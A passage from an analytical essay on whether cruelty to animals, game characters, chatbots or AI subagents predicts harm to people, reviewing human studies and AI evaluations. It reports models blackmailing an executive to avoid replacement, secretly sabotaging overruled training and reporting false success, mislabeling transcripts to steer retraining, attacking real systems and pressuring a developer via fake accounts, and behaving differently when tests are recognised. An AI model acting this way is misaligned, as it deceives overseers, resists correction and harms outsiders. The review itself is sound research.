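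The researchers then analysed particular crimes with a method better suited to small counts. For each crime, they estimated the factor by which each additional slaughterhouse worker multiplies the number of arrests or reports. The table shows what these factors imply for 175 workers.

| | 1994–1997 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | +8% | −11% |
| Arrests for violent crimes | +4% | −10% |
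| Arrests for rape | +1% (not significant) | +6% |
| Arrests for other sex offences | +1% (not significant) | +4% |
| Reports of rape | 0% (not significant) | −11% |

Over the full period, slaughterhouse jobs were associated with fewer arrests, both in total and for violence. Fitzgerald and colleagues think this is probably because the official slaughterhouse category expanded in 1998 to include small businesses that slaughter customers' animals. That change seems too small to explain the result. The average number of slaughterhouse workers per county rose only from 63 to 65 that year, and a little noise in the data should weaken an effect rather than reverse it.

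The estimates also become absurd for large plants. For a county that went from no slaughterhouse workers to 3,750, the factor from the first four years implies more than five times as many arrests, and the factor from the full period implies 92% fewer.

The rise in arrests for rape and other sex offences is the best evidence for Sinclair's idea. Fitzgerald and colleagues think it shows that violence spreads from animals to other victims with little power, such as women and children. But reports of rape fell over the same period. If slaughterhouse work had led men to commit more rapes, reports should probably have risen too. Perhaps the police made arrests in a larger share of cases.

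The comparison with other industries also provides limited evidence. On the arrest scale, the estimated effect of one additional worker was 0.086 for industrial laundries and 0.013 for slaughterhouses. The laundry estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant or to show that slaughterhouses were worse than laundries. In the analysis of all arrests from 1994 to 2002, laundry jobs were associated with significantly more arrests.

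Crime in these counties could have other causes. The magazine Choices reports that poverty rose with meatpacking employment during the 1990s and that wages grew more slowly in counties with the industry. Fitzgerald and colleagues adjusted for poverty but not for wages. *The Slaughterhouse, Social Disorganization, And Violent Crime In Rural Communities* also links slaughterhouses to higher total arrest rates, but county figures can't show who committed the crimes. Fitzgerald and colleagues say their study permits no conclusions about individual workers.

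The study only partly answers Nozick's question about whether butchers commit more murders. It found no significant association between slaughterhouse employment and murder arrests in either period, but murders are so rare in rural counties that it could easily have missed an effect.

### Killing bugs in the laboratory

Experimenters can rule out other causes by choosing at random who does the killing. In 2007 the psychologist Andy Martens and his colleagues introduced a fake extermination machine for such experiments. Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens' Extermination Machine* (2012) quotes their description. Participants dropped live bugs down a tube toward a grinder, but a hidden stopper kept the bugs away from the blades. Bits of paper in the grinder sounded like bugs being torn up.

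*How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers varied how many bugs people had to kill at first, then let them kill as many as they liked. Those who had to kill more at first also tended to kill more voluntarily.

Participants might just have been getting better at using the machine, so in a 2010 experiment summarised in *Crossing the Line* (Lewis, 2010), Martens and his colleagues told some participants that the killing was fake. Everyone put either one or five bugs into the grinder and then continued at their own pace. Those who started with five put more bugs in afterwards only if they believed the bugs were dying.

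Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, then tested whether killing escalates even when the experimenter's instructions stay the same. Fifty students had two 12-second rounds to put woodlice into the machine. The researchers had warmed the woodlice with a hair dryer so that they moved about and were obviously alive. Students who thought they were killing the woodlice put in an average of 4.6 in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Students who knew it was a simulation put in about 5.5 in both rounds.

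The students who believed they were killing bugs finished about where the others had started. To me this looks more like reluctance wearing off, which is roughly what Kant feared, than like a growing taste for killing. The 2010 experiment suggests that fading reluctance may not be the whole explanation. After starting with five bugs, participants put more into the grinder if they thought the bugs were dying than if they knew the machine was harmless. Martens and Kosloff suspect that people also keep killing to justify what they have already done, since a killing can't be undone.

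But the later victims were also bugs, and they came moments after the first. The experiments provide no evidence that people who kill woodlice become more willing to hurt a cat, let alone a person. Nozick could accept these results and still expect no spillover to humans.

Other researchers studied harm to bugs and harm to people in separate experiments, according to Discover's *What happens when you give a sadist a cup of bugs*. They used a written test to identify students with sadistic traits. In one experiment, such students enjoyed killing pill bugs named Muffin, Tootsie and Ike. In the other, such students enjoyed blasting loud noise at a supposed opponent who had done nothing wrong. The same trait thus seems to lie behind both kinds of cruelty, which supports the human version of the signal claim. The experiments don't show that killing bugs would make anyone more willing to blast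 a person with noise.

Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, varied how human the insects in the extermination task seemed. Participants killed more insects and felt less guilty when the insects seemed less human, partly because they found the killing easier to justify.

Webber also describes a 1975 experiment in which participants punished people with what they believed were electric shocks. Participants who overheard the researchers call those people "an animalistic, rotten bunch" punished them more severely. The remark made participants harsher without any earlier practice at harming animals, so the result fits Bryson's view, that the danger comes from thinking of people as less than human, at least as well as it fits Kant's.

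### Violent video games

People who play violent video games know that their victims aren't real. Knowing this may protect them, since participants in the bug experiments who knew that the killing was fake didn't escalate. But pretend violence can produce a physical reaction. In *Simulating murder*, participants carried out pretend violent acts, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face, after being told that the acts were harmless. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched such acts or made harmless movements that took as much effort. Repeated pretend violence could weaken a real aversion to violence, though that study didn't test whether it does.

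Psychologists have argued for decades about whether violent games make players more aggressive toward people. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games more often later became slightly more physically aggressive than would be expected from their earlier aggression. The standardised effect was about 0.11, or 0.08 after adjustment for other differences between the players. In 2020 Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson combined 28 studies of about 21,000 young people and found an effect of about 0.06.

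Both numbers are small and close together. If 0.08 were a simple correlation, about 53% of the young people who were above the median in violent game play would also be above the median in aggression, compared with 47% of the rest. With 0.06, the figures would be 52% and 48%.

The two teams disagree mainly about what such a small effect means. Prescott and her colleagues consider it good evidence that violent games increase aggression, because it remains after adjustment for the players' initial aggression. Drummond and his colleagues found smaller effects in the better-designed studies, and they consider correlations below 0.1 too small to support the theory, since flawed measurements can easily produce them. For example, a teenager who wants to seem tough may exaggerate both how violent his games are and how often he fights.

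Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein tried to avoid this problem in a 2019 study of about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds. They took the violence of each game from official age ratings and asked parents or carers about the teenagers' aggression. They also published their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis with the most interesting result. They found no significant association between playing violent games and aggression.

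Their result counts against a strong link but is compatible with the small effects in the other two papers. With 1,000 participants, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.06 about half the time. Carers also don't see everything teenagers do, and a study at one point in time can't show whether games changed anyone.

Randomised experiments can show cause and effect, but many have far too few participants to do so reliably. In one that Lewis summarises, Ferguson and Stephanie Rueda gave 103 young adults a frustrating task, then had them play no game, a nonviolent game, or a violent game as either a hero or a villain. Which game people played had no effect on their aggression, but each group had only about 26 people. An experiment with two groups would need about 600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.08.

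So violent games may make people slightly more aggressive or have no effect. The studies seem to rule out a large average effect, even though many of these young people had killed thousands of simulated victims. Most players apparently keep the distinction between a game and real life that Nozick thought would prevent spillover.

### Abuse of chatbots and robots

Unlike most video game victims, a chatbot can respond to nearly anything a person says to it. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, in which people were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. They searched users' messages for insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules, and also used a program that detects toxic content. At least one method flagged about 5% of users' messages, but many of these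 weren't aimed at the chatbot; a user might, for example, have asked for a racist joke. The researchers' corrected estimate is that 0.90% of messages mistreated the chatbot, counting both abuse and pressure to break its rules.

Among conversations with at least 12 messages from the user, the share flagged for hostile language such as insults and threats rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. This resembles the escalation in the bug experiments, but it could just be frustration with a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. Users' next messages were hostile after 3.16% of the chatbot's apologies, compared with 1.66% of its other replies, and more than half of the apologies in a sample offered no fix for the problem. The flags were also unreliable, since only 30% of the flagged insults that the researchers checked were genuine.

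Many users were hostile from their first message, before the model had replied. The share of first messages flagged as harassment ranged from 0.20% for one model to 7.03% for another. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the differences between models mostly reflect which users each one attracts. If so, people who abuse chatbots probably already differed from people who don't, and comparing the two groups would have the same problem as comparing animal abusers with their neighbors. The data also don't identify users, so they can't show whether someone who insults one chatbot goes on to insult another, or a person.

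Some studies have found that contact with robots affects how people treat each other, but these are mostly about kindness. Manoli and Pauketat describe an experiment in which people who had interacted with a helpful robot gave more to others than those who had interacted with a less helpful one. In another study, people gave more to charity after a robot hugged them. Both studies varied what the robot did to the person, so they don't show what happens to someone who mistreats a robot.

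Manoli and Pauketat also draw on research into environmental habits. One good habit spreads more easily to similar ones, such as from turning off lights to turning off computers. A good habit also often strengthens people's intentions without changing what they do. If abuse works the same way, people who insult chatbots would be more likely to become rude to strangers online than violent.

For now this is conjecture. Abusing a chatbot could even make someone kinder to people, if it lets him take out his anger on a machine instead of a colleague. Researchers could test this by asking half of a group of volunteers to be rude to a chatbot for a month and the other half to be polite, then comparing how the two halves write to human customer service staff.

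### How far the human evidence applies to AI agents

People who abuse chatbots are probably the closest human parallel to an AI agent that abuses a subagent. In both cases the victim is a language model, the abuse consists of messages, and it is unsettled whether the victim can suffer. But there is less evidence on whether abusing chatbots carries over to how people treat each other than on whether video game violence does.

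Slaughterhouse work resembles reinforcement learning in one respect. Workers are paid for killing animals however they feel about them, and training can likewise reward an agent for threats that get results, whatever its reasons for making them. Video games are a better parallel for an agent that regards subagents as just programs. The small effects of games therefore give the target-specific view some support, at least for people.

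We can't infer from those effects how large the effect would be in a language model. A teenager who plays a violent game for two hours spends much of the rest of the day with real people, who object if he treats them badly. A developer could fine-tune a model entirely on transcripts of mistreatment, with no examples of decent conduct toward people to counteract them. The effect could then be much larger than in the teenager.

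The effect could also be smaller in a model. The human studies suggest that people change partly because their reluctance wears off or because they want to justify what they have done, and a model might have neither reaction.

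## How AI agents treat one another, and whether it matches how they treat people

If mistreating other agents reflects a model's wider character, the models that treat agents worst should also tend to treat people worst. Researchers have measured how leading models treat both, but mostly in separate experiments, so any comparison has to combine tests with different designs and purposes.

### Kindness that depends on the setting

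Cassel and colleagues placed five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3) in seven settings where they could help, protect or ignore another model. In one, a reviewer made hostile comments about a subagent's work, and the subagent's manager could comfort it or complain about the reviewer. In another, an agent on a shared channel was struggling with a mathematical proof. Three settings involved sharing computing time or other resources. In the other two, the tested model either built experiments that might distress another model or monitored a conversation in which one agent spoke harshly to another.

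Claude showed the most regard overall, but it led in only three of the seven settings. Grok almost never comforted a subagent and never comforted a struggling peer. But it gave up more places in the queue for computing time than any other model, and was the most likely to step in when an agent in a monitored conversation was distressed. Grok would therefore seem the coldest of the five models or the most generous, depending on whether someone looked only at its messages or only at the queue.

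The other models were uneven too. GPT-5.5 shared resources more readily than it offered comfort, while Claude did the opposite. Gemini offered practical help to a struggling peer in 29% of sessions, more than any other model, but showed almost no concern for the models it experimented on.

GPT-5.5's last place in the overall ranking is not evidence that it would mistreat anyone. An agent can be cold without being cruel, and a low score may even reflect loyalty to the operator, whose jobs needed the computing time that a more generous agent would give away.

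The agents asking for help came closer to mistreatment. When a model refused to give up its places in the queue, the agent that needed them occasionally tried to trick it. In a fake system message, a Gemini agent told a Kimi agent that the simulation was over and that it should cancel a set of jobs. The targets generally recognized such messages as fake. The scores for regard leave these tricks out because they measure only the agent being asked for help.

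Claude's kindness also depended on who it thought the other agent was. Across settings, it showed regard 48% of the time toward other Claude models and 36% toward models from other companies. In the experiment with swapped name tags, Claude shared resources in 51% or 15% of runs, depending on the label. The label had a significant effect, but the actual model behind it did not. Claude usually explained its choices without mentioning the label, saying that sharing was efficient or that it needed to focus on its own task.

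If a name tag can more than triple how often Claude shares with another model, a sign that the recipient is human might change its conduct just as much. Cassel and colleagues cite an experiment with trust games, in which one player hands over money in the hope that the other will return some of it. Most models sent less money to AI partners than to humans. This modestly supports the target-specific view, although distrust isn't mistreatment, and the models that sent the least to AI partners may also have sent the least to humans.

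### Sabotage between agents

Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions is a better test of mistreatment. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours. They based the design on behavior they had seen in real use.

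With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code so the others would leave it alone.

The researchers sorted the episodes into four groups by how the conflict ended. It ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a way to settle it. In the fourth group, the conflict never ended. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

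The truce rate makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was. In some episodes, a Mythos agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. In other episodes, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and one agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor its own language. A tester measuring mistreatment would also need to count the sabotage before the truce.

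It's also unclear whether the agents knew they were fighting other agents. One copy of Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access but noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". The sabotage is some evidence of how the agents would treat people if they thought their rivals might be human engineers, but it could be an example of the target-specific view if they thought the rivals were programs.

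Agents have also fought over resources without anyone setting up a conflict. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports at least one "multiagent turf war" during early internal use. Agents working in parallel on mathematical problems used aggressive tactics against each other to finish their own. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes what seems to be the same case. The agents were accidentally sharing files, tools and a limited allowance of software requests, and they disabled rival agents while trying to avoid being disabled themselves. Anthropic reportedly did not explain how they did this, but saw it as destructive behavior in pursuit of a goal that people had set. If that is right, the worrying trait is a willingness to remove obstacles, human or not,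 rather than hostility toward other agents.

Models from different companies may differ in how readily they attack each other. Cassel and colleagues cite a simulation in which agents competed for scarce resources. GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50%, whereas Claude models put sharing ahead of attacking. They also cite the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which measures how far managers go to coerce subagents that refuse a task. Claude models escalated least on this benchmark.

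### Harm to people in simulated companies

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models for agentic misalignment, its term for a model deliberately choosing a harmful act to reach its own goal or protect itself. In the best-known test, the model managed email for a fictional company and had instructions to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a model with different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

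The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the model's only way to protect its goal. They found that models preferred ethical methods when these were available, and saw no such misbehavior when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. The agents rewriting a shared program, by contrast, could talk to each other or ask a human to decide. Their sabotage therefore suggests more willingness to do harm than the same amount of blackmail would, although blackmailing a person is worse than locking an agent out of a machine.

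The blackmail results don't match how models treated other agents in the simulation with scarce resources. GPT-4o attacked other agents most often but tried blackmail in only 15% of runs. The Gemini 2.5 models attacked less often and tried blackmail in about 95%. Claude models preferred to share with other agents, yet most Claude models in Anthropic's tests tried blackmail in more than half of their runs.

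Under the signal claim, we would expect roughly the opposite order. But this comparison covers models from only three companies, and the Claude versions may have differed between the two studies. GPT-4o might also have blackmailed less because, as a weaker model, it was worse at noticing that the affair gave it leverage.

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models for other kinds of harm. In one scenario, an AI company was about to train a model in a way that would remove the model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent running the project had objected, and the humans in charge had overruled it. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data the training needed with zeros, then reported that everything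 had gone well.

By contrast, Gemini complied every time Cassel and colleagues asked it to build training that would make a model report being content whatever its actual state. The two requests raise a similar concern about a model's ability to report on itself. The main difference seems to be that Lynch and colleagues had given Gemini a history of objecting. A tester who had seen only one of these results would have badly mispredicted the other, much as situationists would expect.

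In a second scenario, a founder who was closing his company asked the agent to tidy up the files. He had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. Lynch and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent altered or created company records in a way that could hide evidence against him. Grok 4.3 did so in 19 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. This test measures obedience to a dishonest person more than a wish to harm the investors, so it may have little to do with how an agent behaves when it is in charge.

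Claude did worse on a test of honesty. The researchers asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its operator, and told them that transcripts labeled disobedient would be used to train future models not to behave that way. In every transcript, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly labeled the refusals obedient in 74% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that labeling the refusals obedient would discourage them, Claude's error rate fell to 3%.

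Claude was unlikely to falsify records for a dishonest founder but quite willing to mislead the people training a model in order to protect behavior it approved of. The transcripts involved issues that Claude models care about, and other models might also be dishonest about issues that matter to them. Still, it is hard to give a model a single score for how it treats people when its conduct varies this much with the reason for the harm.

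### What a comparison of five models can show

Four of the five models that Cassel and colleagues studied were also in both scenarios about the AI company and the founder. The fifth was Kimi, and Lynch and colleagues used an earlier version of it, K2.6. The table ranks the models by their regard for other agents, with 1 as the highest, and shows how often they harmed or defied people.

| Model | Rank for regard | Interfered with training | Altered company records |
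|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Kimi | 2 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Regard for agents has a rank correlation of 0.5 with leaving company records alone, which seems to support the signal claim, but −0.1 with leaving the training alone. If we drop Kimi because the versions differ, the correlations become 0.8 and 0.

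None of these figures is strong evidence, because five models can easily rank similarly on both measures by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders. If conduct toward agents were unrelated to conduct toward people, each order would be equally likely. One order matches a given ranking exactly, and four others differ only by swapping two neighbors, which gives a correlation of 0.9. A correlation of at least 0.9 would therefore occur by chance in 5 of 120 cases, or in 10 of 120 (*p* = 0.083) counting equally strong negative correlations.

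Even a correlation of 0.9 would therefore not reach the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A correlation at least as strong as the observed 0.5, in either direction, would occur by chance 45% of the time. With only four models, one at least as strong as 0.8 would occur by chance a third of the time.

Running each model more often would make its score more precise, which would help a little. Interference in 5 of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%, so the order of Claude, Grok and GPT-5.5 on that test could easily change. But researchers would also need more models, about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 and about 90 for a correlation of 0.3. These figures assume independent models. Several versions of Claude share much of their training, so they would count for less than the same number of unrelated models.

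Lynch and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank models. They tried each scenario on a few models and changed it until something interesting happened. A model may therefore have scored well because nobody had looked as hard for its weaknesses.

Their two tests don't correlate well with each other, either. Across the 12 models that took both, the rank correlation between interfering with the training and altering company records is −0.14. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to moderately positive. But the result resembles the near-zero average correlation that Zaman and colleagues found between manipulation tasks. If one kind of harm to people poorly predicts another, how a model treats other agents is unlikely to predict every kind well.

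The Claude models in the experiment on incompatible instructions provide slight evidence in the other direction. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were much worse than Opus 4.8 at settling conflicts with other agents. They also interfered with the training more often, in 11 and 13 of 20 runs compared with 5 for Opus 4.8. A model that keeps fighting rival agents instead of stopping to ask may also override its human colleagues. But Sonnet 4.6 never altered the founder's records, and three models from one company can't establish a pattern.

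### One model with agents and with people

Besides comparing many models, researchers can look for a connection by examining whether a single model treats agents and people alike. Mythos 5 is an interesting case because it has harmed real people.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

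Someone who knew only about the 98% of conflicts that ended in a truce would probably not have expected this. The maths problems would have been a better warning. In both cases, Mythos 5 seems to have treated others as obstacles to a task, whether they were agents using up shared resources or a developer whose approval it needed. According to its system card, it also occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve users' goals. A common cause like this could make the signal claim true. But a tester could have found it by watching how the model deals with any obstacle, including a blocked website, without paying special attention to how it treats agents.

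Good relations between agents can make it easier for them to harm people. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how copies of Mythos 5 in the UK test coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. These agents cooperated with each other while they harmed outsiders, so the absence of mistreatment among them would have been falsely reassuring.

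Anderson, a research strategist writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also describes a case in which Claude mistreated both other agents and customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened its rivals and refused to give refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When the company omitted both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared.

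This result fits the signal claim better than the others do, since threats to rivals and unfairness to customers appeared and disappeared together. But it doesn't establish that one led to the other. Threatening a rival and keeping a customer's money can both raise profits, so training for business tasks could have encouraged them separately. Anthropic also removed two kinds of training at once, so it's hard to tell what effect each one had. And the customers were simulated, so Claude might have treated real ones better.

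### Models that recognise a test

Many of these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises or suspects that it is in a test. In one of the 2025 experiments, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. Claude misbehaved more when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was in a test.

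Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can create a false connection between how models treat agents and how they treat people. Suppose two models each mistreat agents in 40% of runs and harm people in 20% when they believe the situation is real, but do neither when they recognise a test. The first model recognises 10% of tests and the second recognises 60%. In testing, the first will mistreat agents in 36% of runs and harm people in 18%, while the second will do so in 16% and 8%. A tester would conclude that the model that treats agents better is also safer for people, although the two are equally dangerous outside tests.

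A model's ability to recognise tests could also hide a real connection between how it treats other agents and how it treats people. If the tests with fictional executives are easy to recognise and the tests with subagents look like ordinary work, a ruthless model might mistreat the subagents and leave the executives alone.

Researchers often check whether a model mentions being in a test. Cassel and colleagues found such remarks in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but acknowledge that models may have been influenced without mentioning it. When they used name tags to look for signs that Claude favored other Claude models, Claude admitted to being influenced in 10% of transcripts and didn't mention the other agent's identity at all in 71%. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is similarly weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one, especially since the researchers could see only summaries of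 most models' reasoning.

Models may also respond to hints about what a researcher is interested in. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build an experiment that gave another model impossible tasks. Claude added protections for that model 51% of the time when the request gave no reason for the research, but 98% of the time when one added sentence described it as research on AI welfare. This shows how easily a cue in the request can change the result, though it doesn't mean that Claude thought it was in a test.

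In the summer 2026 tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs about the AI company, while no model from another company did so in more than two. Gemini secretly sabotaged the training in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The small difference gives no sign that suspecting a test made Gemini behave better. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that the suspicion and the sabotage had a common cause, such as Gemini finding the scenario contrived and playing along with the story.

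Mythos 5 also mentioned more often than earlier models that it was in a test. Anthropic concluded that this probably hadn't distorted its assessment much, partly because some of the tests used Anthropic's own real code, and the model seemed to have trouble telling those tests from ordinary work. But Anthropic later listed as a limitation of its risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

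Believing that a situation is real doesn't necessarily make a model stop, either. After other cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harming someone but continued the attack.

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like the one in the UK, but it isn't clear that they would be safer in real use. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising the test. Mythos 5 might likewise have made the truces partly because it suspected that someone was watching how it handled the conflict.

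Another problem with tests that compare how models treat agents and people is that the subagents and peers were usually real models, but the people were fictional. In the summer 2026 scenarios, another AI ran the simulation and supplied the humans' messages. A model that recognized that the people were fictional could reasonably conclude that lying to the project leader would hurt nobody, but that deleting the files would really destroy another agent's work. Its behavior toward the fictional humans would then be poor evidence of how it treats real ones.

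## Whether training in one kind of harm spreads to others

To learn what training in mistreatment would do to a model, researchers have to train it in one kind of harm and then test it for others. Comparing finished models can't show this. Since 2025 many researchers have run such tests, mostly after training models on bad code and bad advice, and they have found that training in one kind of harm can lead to surprisingly different kinds.

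### The insecure-code experiment

The finding was accidental, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Jan Betley and his colleagues collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this data. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

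The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what a bored person might do. Many of its answers were normal, but others were malicious. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

On eight such questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. That rate is probably too high as a general estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked those eight questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

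Almost any fine-tuning can make a model behave a little worse, so the experiment needed controls. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The team trained one model on secure code written for the same requests, and another on the same insecure code but with the requests changed so that the user had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code didn't cause the effect by itself. It also mattered that the assistant gave the code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

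The model still refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe, so its training had not simply made it comply with harmful requests. They also tested models fine-tuned to comply with such requests, and those models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often.

This is the kind of experiment that the shaping claim requires, except that the training was in bad code instead of mistreatment.

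### Training data that spreads harm

Training on bad advice caused misalignment more effectively than training on insecure code. Researchers at Imperial College London made three datasets of reckless advice, one each on medicine, finance and sports. In one example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and the assistant recommends cryptocurrency. Models fine-tuned on this advice gave malicious answers about 40% of the time, and their answers were more coherent than those of the insecure-code model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that all four of its models became misaligned after training on each of these datasets, including models that had behaved much better than the others beforehand.

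In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on answers to questions in eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated thousands of questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

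Researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which matters for agents because a developer can reward threats without writing any examples of them. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that scored wrong answers higher than right ones. The model learned only from its own attempts and their scores, yet it became misaligned in several of the subjects they tried. A version without safety training became much more misaligned.

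Training evidently doesn't need a human victim to affect how a model talks about humans. This matters here because a model trained to threaten subagents may have harmed nobody, whereas insecure code and reckless advice both harm the user. Those experiments alone could show only that harming people in one way leads to harming them in others. But some training data that caused emergent misalignment had no victim. Betley's team produced it with lists of numbers that have evil associations, such as 666. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, produced it with a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos.

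The spread can also be selective. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including abusive content, hostility to humans and deception. Their measure is the share of the remaining room for bad behavior that the training used up:

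shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that went from deceiving in 50% of its answers to 75% would score 0.5. The researchers left out test questions on the same subject as the training, so a model trained on bad medical advice could not raise its score by giving more of it.

Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its shift. Qwen may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Copies trained on the same prompts but with good answers hardly changed.

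Gemma-4-31B's average shift was only 0.079, and its shifts for abuse and hostility to humans were both below 0.07, but its shift for deception was 0.425. If training in threats had a similar effect, a tester who looked only for hostility toward people would miss most of the damage.

Small details of the data can matter a great deal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. Most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

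### The persona account

According to the persona account, fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can lead it to talk of enslaving humanity because the training strengthens a bad character the model has already learned. Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, which requires learning how both good and bad people talk. When fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens one of the bad characters, the model answers other questions as that character would.

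Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that request. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code could be malicious or incompetent, but is probably not a skilled and honest assistant. If the stranger had asked for flawed code, supplying it would not be a sign of malice. This explains why Betley's team saw no broad misalignment in the model trained on examples where users asked for flawed code.

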